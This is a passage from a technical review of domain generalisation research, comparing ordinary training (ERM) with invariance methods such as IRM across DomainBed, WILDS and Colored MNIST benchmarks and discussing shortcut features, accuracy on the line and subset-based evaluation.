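| VLCS | 0% | 82.4 | 78.0 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 0% | 23.1 | 51.2 | 59.5 | 67.4 |
| WILDS satellite images | 0% | 19.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
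| WILDS tumour images | 0% | 55.3 | 89.4 | 93.7 | 95.9 |

On PACS, CLIP does as well without the three training environments as with them, so a high score there cannot show that a network learned to generalise from paintings and cartoons to sketches. On Terra Incognita, however, CLIP needs the training data to reach a useful accuracy.

Duplicates do not explain most of the improvement. If 8% of Office-Home pictures are duplicates, memorising them could add at most eight points, and only if the network would otherwise have misclassified them all. DINOv2 raised accuracy there by 12 points. Its largest gain, 16 points, was on Terra Incognita, where the search found no duplicates in 200 pictures. The true rate there could still be as high as about 1.5%, but that is far too low to explain the gain. Familiarity with similar objects and styles, together with better pretraining methods, is a more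 likely explanation.

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) proposes separating familiar from unfamiliar pictures within each dataset. It scores how well each picture matches its label in a pretrained image-text model, then divides five DomainBed datasets into well-matched and poorly matched subsets. Researchers can then test whether a method helps on pictures that pretraining has not already matched well to their labels. Most of the lowest-scoring pictures have wrong labels, so that end of the scale needs careful handling.

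### Predictors that know their environment

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization*, argue that ordinary training is also hard to beat because most image benchmarks have covariate shift, so one labelling rule works in every environment. They distinguish pooled ERM, which learns a predictor $f(x)$ from the input alone, from domain-informed ERM, which learns $f(x, m)$. Here $m$ is information about the environment, such as a description or a sample of its unlabelled inputs.

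Suppose two equally common groups of readers rate the same sentence. Readers in the first group call it positive 90% of the time, and those in the second 20% of the time. ERM trained on the pooled ratings, 55% of which are positive, predicts "positive" for everybody and is wrong 45% of the time. A predictor that is given the reader's group is wrong 10% of the time for the first group and 20% for the second, or 15% on average. No invariant predictor could match this, because the correct answer depends on the environment, which here is the reader's group.

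Zhu and colleagues prove that the reduction in error is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f^*_{\text{pool}}(X) \neq f^*_{\text{informed}}(X,M)\}\big],$$

where the two functions are the best possible predictors of each kind and $\gamma$ is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels. In the example, the predictors disagree for half the readers, with a gap of 0.6, so the bound is 0.3. This equals the actual reduction. Under covariate shift the best predictors agree, so the information cannot help a sufficiently flexible model. This may explain why MTL, which gives the classifier a summary of its environment, did no better than ERM in DomainBed.

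Their largest gain was in predicting sentiment ratings by 1,481 people who often disagreed. A language model given each person's demographic profile predicted 90.5% of ratings correctly, compared with 49.1% for pooled ERM and 48.1% for IRM. This effect is surprisingly large for demographic information, and a detailed profile may partly identify the individual. On PACS, a text description of the style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small DINOv2 network, but a large CLIP network scored 98.6% with or without the description.

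Using unlabelled test inputs goes beyond domain generalisation as most benchmarks define it, and still requires extrapolation. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, digit and colour agree in 70% of examples in one training environment and 65% in the other, but in only 30% of test examples. Unlabelled test data would reveal a change, but a predictor trained on those two environments has no example of how to respond when agreement is 30%.

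### Text, tables and combined inputs

ERM also holds up well on text. One WILDS dataset contains Amazon reviews, with each reviewer as an environment, and the task is to predict star ratings for reviewers not seen in training. Zhu and colleagues quote the official results for one language model:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|
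| ERM | 72.0 | 54.2 |
| CORAL | 71.1 | 52.9 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 52.4 |
| GroupDRO | 70.0 | 53.3 |

IRM trails ERM even on 10th-percentile accuracy, which should favour methods that improve predictions for the worst-served reviewers. With a newer language model, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised ERM's average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4% and its 10th-percentile accuracy from 55.1% to 56.4%. The 10th-percentile gain is not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

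The evidence from tabular regression is weaker, because the house-price test by Wang, Lai and Zhong did not include ERM.

In their tests on combined inputs such as video and sound, Dong and colleagues also trained networks on data from the test environment to estimate how much room for improvement remained. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two rows are for video and sound.

| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test environment |
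|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment of video clips | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

The best method closed 45% of the gap in the kitchens but only about 10% for sentiment and for the second set of actions. Much of the remaining gap may be impossible to close without test data. The benchmark does not include IRM, and many of its methods address problems specific to combined inputs, such as one input dominating the others. Their gains over ERM are therefore not evidence that invariance helps.

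## Whether the benchmarks test for invariance

A benchmark can reward invariance only if a predictor that ignores the spurious features is more accurate in the held-out environment than one that uses them. Otherwise even a perfect invariance method could at best tie with ERM, and the near-ties between IRM and ERM in DomainBed would be weak evidence against IRM.

### When IRM can beat ERM

Under covariate shift, as Ahuja and colleagues proved, IRM can only match ERM, at a small extra cost in data. When a learner chooses among $N$ predictors, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest risk, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if it has more than

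$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L$ is an upper limit on the loss. For large $N$, the corresponding number for IRM has $4N$ in place of $2N$. With a million predictors and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 4% more examples.

IRM's advantage is limited to spurious features that share a hidden cause with the label or are effects of it. Ahuja and colleagues compared these cases with covariate shift in four versions of Colored MNIST:

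| Version | Why colour is informative | Random label flips | Result in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Images whose colour matches the label are more likely to enter the training data | None | ERM and IRM about equal |
| Original | The label influences the colour | 25% | IRM better |
| Hidden common cause | The random flips influence the colour | 25% | IRM better, but close to guessing |
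| Hybrid | Both the label and the flips influence the colour | 25% | IRM better |

In the covariate-shift version, colour agrees with the label exactly as often as in the original. IRM has no advantage because the digit determines the label completely, so a predictor that recognises digits well gains nothing from colour. A large change in a spurious correlation therefore separates the methods only if the spurious feature adds information that the stable features lack.

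A real network may still rely on the background under covariate shift, for instance because it was trained on too few pictures to learn the animal's shape. The theory gives no reason to expect IRM to correct this, since both methods converge towards the same solution.

### What changes between DomainBed's environments

Most of DomainBed's datasets resemble the covariate-shift version. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) notes that in standard domain generalisation benchmarks, features specific to one environment do not correlate with the classes. In PACS, for example, dogs and guitars both appear as sketches, so a network cannot identify the object by style alone, though it may use style together with content. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a network can classify most of the training birds by the background alone.

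*OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where new kinds of input appear, such as a style absent from training, from correlation shift, where the relation between a feature and the label changes. The paper compared algorithms on benchmarks dominated by each kind and found that methods that were strong on one had limitations on the other. An average over DomainBed mixes the two kinds, though diversity shift dominates in six of its seven datasets.

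Some benchmark designers have aimed for covariate shift. *NICO++* (2023) measured how much the inputs and the labelling relation change in PACS, VLCS, DomainNet, Office-Home and several other datasets. Its own dataset has the most change in the inputs and the least in the labelling relation, which the paper presents as an advantage. That is reasonable for testing whether networks work on unfamiliar pictures, but it removes the condition under which IRM should beat ERM.

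Style benchmarks do not fit the covariate-shift theorem exactly either. Ahuja and colleagues assume that every kind of input can occur in every environment, but a pencil sketch never occurs among the photographs in PACS. The hidden style is new to the network, so success depends on how the network extrapolates, which neither objective controls. Terra Incognita is a less clear case of covariate shift, because when an infrared picture is too blurred to show the species, the best guess depends on which animals are common at that camera, which varies from place to place.

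A low score in a hidden environment also doesn't identify which part of the predictor failed. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) isolates failures of the classifier by holding the features fixed, and reports that this significantly improved generalisation even with the most basic algorithms. In such cases the features were already adequate and the classifier failed to use them well.

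### Accuracy on the line

Networks that are more accurate on new data from the training environments are often more accurate in an unseen environment too. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line". Miller and colleagues, who described it in 2021, define it by the condition

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f))\right| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } f.$$

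Here $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$ is accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}$ is accuracy in the new environment, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. If $\epsilon$ is small and $a$ is positive, the transformed accuracies lie close to an upward-sloping line.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks showing accuracy on the line are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization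 Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one condition is that the spurious correlation reverses in the new environment or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough.

A small Gaussian example shows how far a spurious correlation must shift before ERM does worse than a rule that uses only the stable feature. Take one stable and one spurious feature, independent given the label, each with variance 1 and a training mean of 1 for positive labels and $-1$ for negative ones. ERM gives them equal weight. If the spurious means change to $m$ and $-m$, the ERM rule's accuracy becomes $\Phi\big((1+m)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, while the stable-feature rule stays at 84.1%. ERM therefore does worse only when $m$ falls below $\sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.41$.

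| Spurious mean $m$ in the new environment | ERM rule | Stable feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The invariant rule performs better only if the correlation loses more than half its strength, though the correlation does not have to reverse. At $m = 0.7$, the spurious feature has become less reliable but is still worth using, so ERM would score higher than a perfect invariance method on a benchmark with that much change.

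*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a matching simulation with linear regression. The predictor that used every feature was more accurate than the causal predictor when the non-causal features kept their relation to the label, and less accurate when that relation reversed. According to the paper, the relation hardly changes in the datasets that Nastl and Hardt examined in 2024, so causal predictors have little chance to show an advantage on them.

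Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line and only a few are well specified for testing invariance. The audited datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The researchers recommend prioritising datasets without accuracy on the line and not averaging results across datasets, because an average would hide the difference between the two kinds.

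The argument explains why ERM could win on these benchmarks without being robust. But an observed line is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest, because it depends on which networks the researchers compare. Suppose the spurious feature in the Gaussian example is useless in the new environment ($m = 0$), and a better network extracts the stable feature twice as clearly, with a mean of 2. With ERM, the better network is more accurate both in training (98.7% against 92.1%) and in the new environment (96.3% against 76.0%). Yet without the spurious feature, both networks would do better in the new environment, with the better one reaching 97.7% and the other 84.1%. Networks that extract the stable feature more clearly can therefore produce a rising line even where invariance would help.

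Whether a dataset passes an accuracy-on-the-line check can also depend on label noise and how long the networks train. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added label noise to a version of Colored MNIST and to satellite images. On the coloured digits, accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy in the test environment rose together at low noise, but at higher noise the networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were less accurate in the test environment. The noisy satellite images also showed this negative relationship, unless early stopping kept the networks from fitting every noisy label.

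### Reversals hidden in the average

A rising line for a whole environment can also conceal parts of it where the line falls. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the same training environments.
2. Record which examples from the hidden environment each network classifies correctly.
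3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with accuracy in the training environments.
4. Measure the correlation again on networks that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset and hidden environment | Networks trained | Hidden examples | Subset with a reversed line | Share |
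|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Toxic comments, demographic groups | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Chest X-rays, one hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

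On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole hidden environment and −0.60 on the subset. At the camera-trap location, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 pictures. That subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded pictures, such as one of a centred bobcat in daylight, tended to resemble the training data.

Testing on separate networks guards against finding a negative correlation by chance in a search over so many subsets. The reversal persisted, though more weakly, when the search and the test used different families of architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal.

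It is harder to show that spurious features are the cause. Wrong labels could produce a similar pattern, because the predictions of accurate networks would match them less often. Mislabelling is a more plausible explanation for 250 sketches than for three-quarters of a large X-ray collection. AI-generated descriptions of the selected pictures, such as "frost" and "motion blur" for Terra Incognita, were too inconsistent to show which explanation is right.

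These results cast some doubt on the claim that photographic benchmarks contain no harmful shortcuts. PACS seems to contain few, but VLCS and Terra Incognita may contain many that are not visible in the average. However, the experiments measured correlations across networks and did not test whether IRM improves accuracy on the selected examples.

### Other explanations for ERM's success

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, propose that ERM does well when the training environments differ strongly. In their main experiment, they trained networks on two pairs of Colored MNIST environments. The table gives percentage accuracy in the test environment, where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

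| Method | Colour noise of 10% and 20% in training | Colour noise of 10% and 50% in training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3 ± 1.6 | 49.5 ± 0.9 |
| ERM++ | 27.3 ± 1.3 | 49.3 ± 1.7 |
| V-REx | 28.0 ± 2.5 | 49.4 ± 2.2 |
| IRM | 15.2 ± 2.6 | 57.4 ± 4.8 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 64.5 ± 1.3 | 64.5 ± 1.3 |

The wider pair helped every method, IRM most. Zheng and Teng also swapped the colours of the test images to see how much accuracy depended on colour. The swap changed ERM's accuracy in the test environment by 57 points with the original pair and 27 with the wider pair. For IRM, the changes were 72 and 10 points.

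Zheng and Teng's explanation for ERM confuses the difference between the training environments with the average reliability of colour. ERM trains only on the pooled data, so the rule it learns depends on the average. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled examples from the first pair of environments and 70% of those from the second, while the digit agrees in 75% of both. Environments with colour noise of 0% and 30% would differ three times as much as the first pair, but the pooled data would be the same and ERM would learn the same rule. In further runs, they held the first environment at 10% noise and raised the second from 20% to 55%, so the difference and the average noise rose together.

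The same problem affects their regression test, which resembles the three-variable example in which $Y$ has a cause and an effect. The noise in $Y$ has variance 1. The noise in the effect has variances from 1 to 3 across three environments, or from 1 to 30 across thirty. ERM puts a weight of 0.33 on the effect with three environments and 0.06 with thirty. A single environment with a variance of 15.5, the average of the thirty, would also give 0.06, with no shift.

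Zheng and Teng support their argument with an error bound that improves as $\alpha$, an upper limit on how much the environments differ, grows. Nearly identical environments also satisfy a large limit, so the bound cannot show that larger differences help. The bound also requires more than three environments, whereas the Colored MNIST experiment trains on two.

Wang, Wu and Zhang instead attribute the ties on DomainBed to a shortage of training environments, an explanation that concerns the specialised methods more than ERM. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, they prove a lower limit on the number of training environments needed for a small error in a new one. Zheng and Teng object that a shortage can explain poor scores but not why ERM sometimes does well with few environments.

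Label noise can explain more specifically why ERM fails on Colored MNIST, since the random label flips make colour worth using. *Understanding Domain Generalization*, a 2024 paper, shows that several specialised algorithms are in theory robust to such noise and can learn the invariant features despite it. However, its experiments on synthetic and real datasets with added label noise found no clear evidence that this robustness generally improves performance.

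### Tests with deliberate spurious features

Researchers can build benchmarks that penalise reliance on spurious features, even if ordinary ones rarely do. *Spawrious* (2023) is motivated by a gap in existing benchmarks. Waterbirds and CelebA contain strong spurious correlations but no unseen test environment. A WILDS dataset of satellite images has an unseen environment, but its test images were taken some years later and do not reverse the correlations seen in training. Colored MNIST has both strong spurious correlations and an unseen environment, but coloured digits are much simpler than real backgrounds.

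The *Spawrious* image benchmark combines an unseen environment with two kinds of spurious correlation. In a one-to-one correlation, each class goes with one background, such as cows with grass and camels with sand. In a many-to-many correlation, a group of classes goes with a group of backgrounds. During training, for instance, cows and sheep might appear on grass or in forest, and camels and goats on sand or rock, so the background narrows down the class without determining it. The pairings are then swapped in the test environment. According to the paper, no earlier benchmark had explicit training and test environments for many-to-many correlations.

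Clinical data provide a test closer to practical use. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shifts to medical datasets, including spurious correlations that reverse in the test environment. Specialised methods sometimes outperformed ERM, but the gains were limited and became significant only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, the specialised methods performed far worse than an ERM model trained on data without the added correlation.

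The two-bit version of Colored MNIST suggests why gains might appear only when the spurious correlation is extreme. If the digit is right 75% of the time and colour is right less often, the best rule on the pooled data classifies by the digit. Its accuracy is then 75% in every environment, and removing colour gains nothing. If colour is right 80% of the time, the best rule classifies by colour, and its accuracy drops to 10% in the reversed environment. With many features the change would be more gradual, but a moderate spurious correlation can still leave ERM's decisions mostly unchanged.

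The clinical study also shows that a model trained on the test environment can give a misleading upper limit. The one in the study scored exceptionally well because it used the reversed correlation, and it would transfer very poorly to other environments. In the two-bit problem, a colour rule fitted to the reversed environment would be 90% accurate there, compared with 75% for the digit rule.

The designers of constructed tests must already know the shortcut, and somebody who knows it can often remove it directly. In Colored MNIST, for example, making the images grey worked better than IRMv1. The tests still have some value, because the algorithm receives only environment labels and has to find the shortcut itself. But success with a shortcut that a designer can describe, such as colour, may not carry over to one that nobody has noticed.

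Medical images show how serious this is. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. A designer can see a chest tube and build a test around it. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues note that AI systems can also predict a patient's race from chest X-rays using features that people have so far been unable to perceive, so no designer could deliberately vary them.

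Researchers can test for shortcuts without naming them first in two ways. They can look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change many correlations at once, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest. They can also use subsets like those found by OODSelect. Finding these subsets takes labelled data from the hidden environment and up to 4,200 trained networks per dataset, but the OODSelect researchers have released their selections, so others can compare IRM with well-tuned ERM on them without repeating the search.
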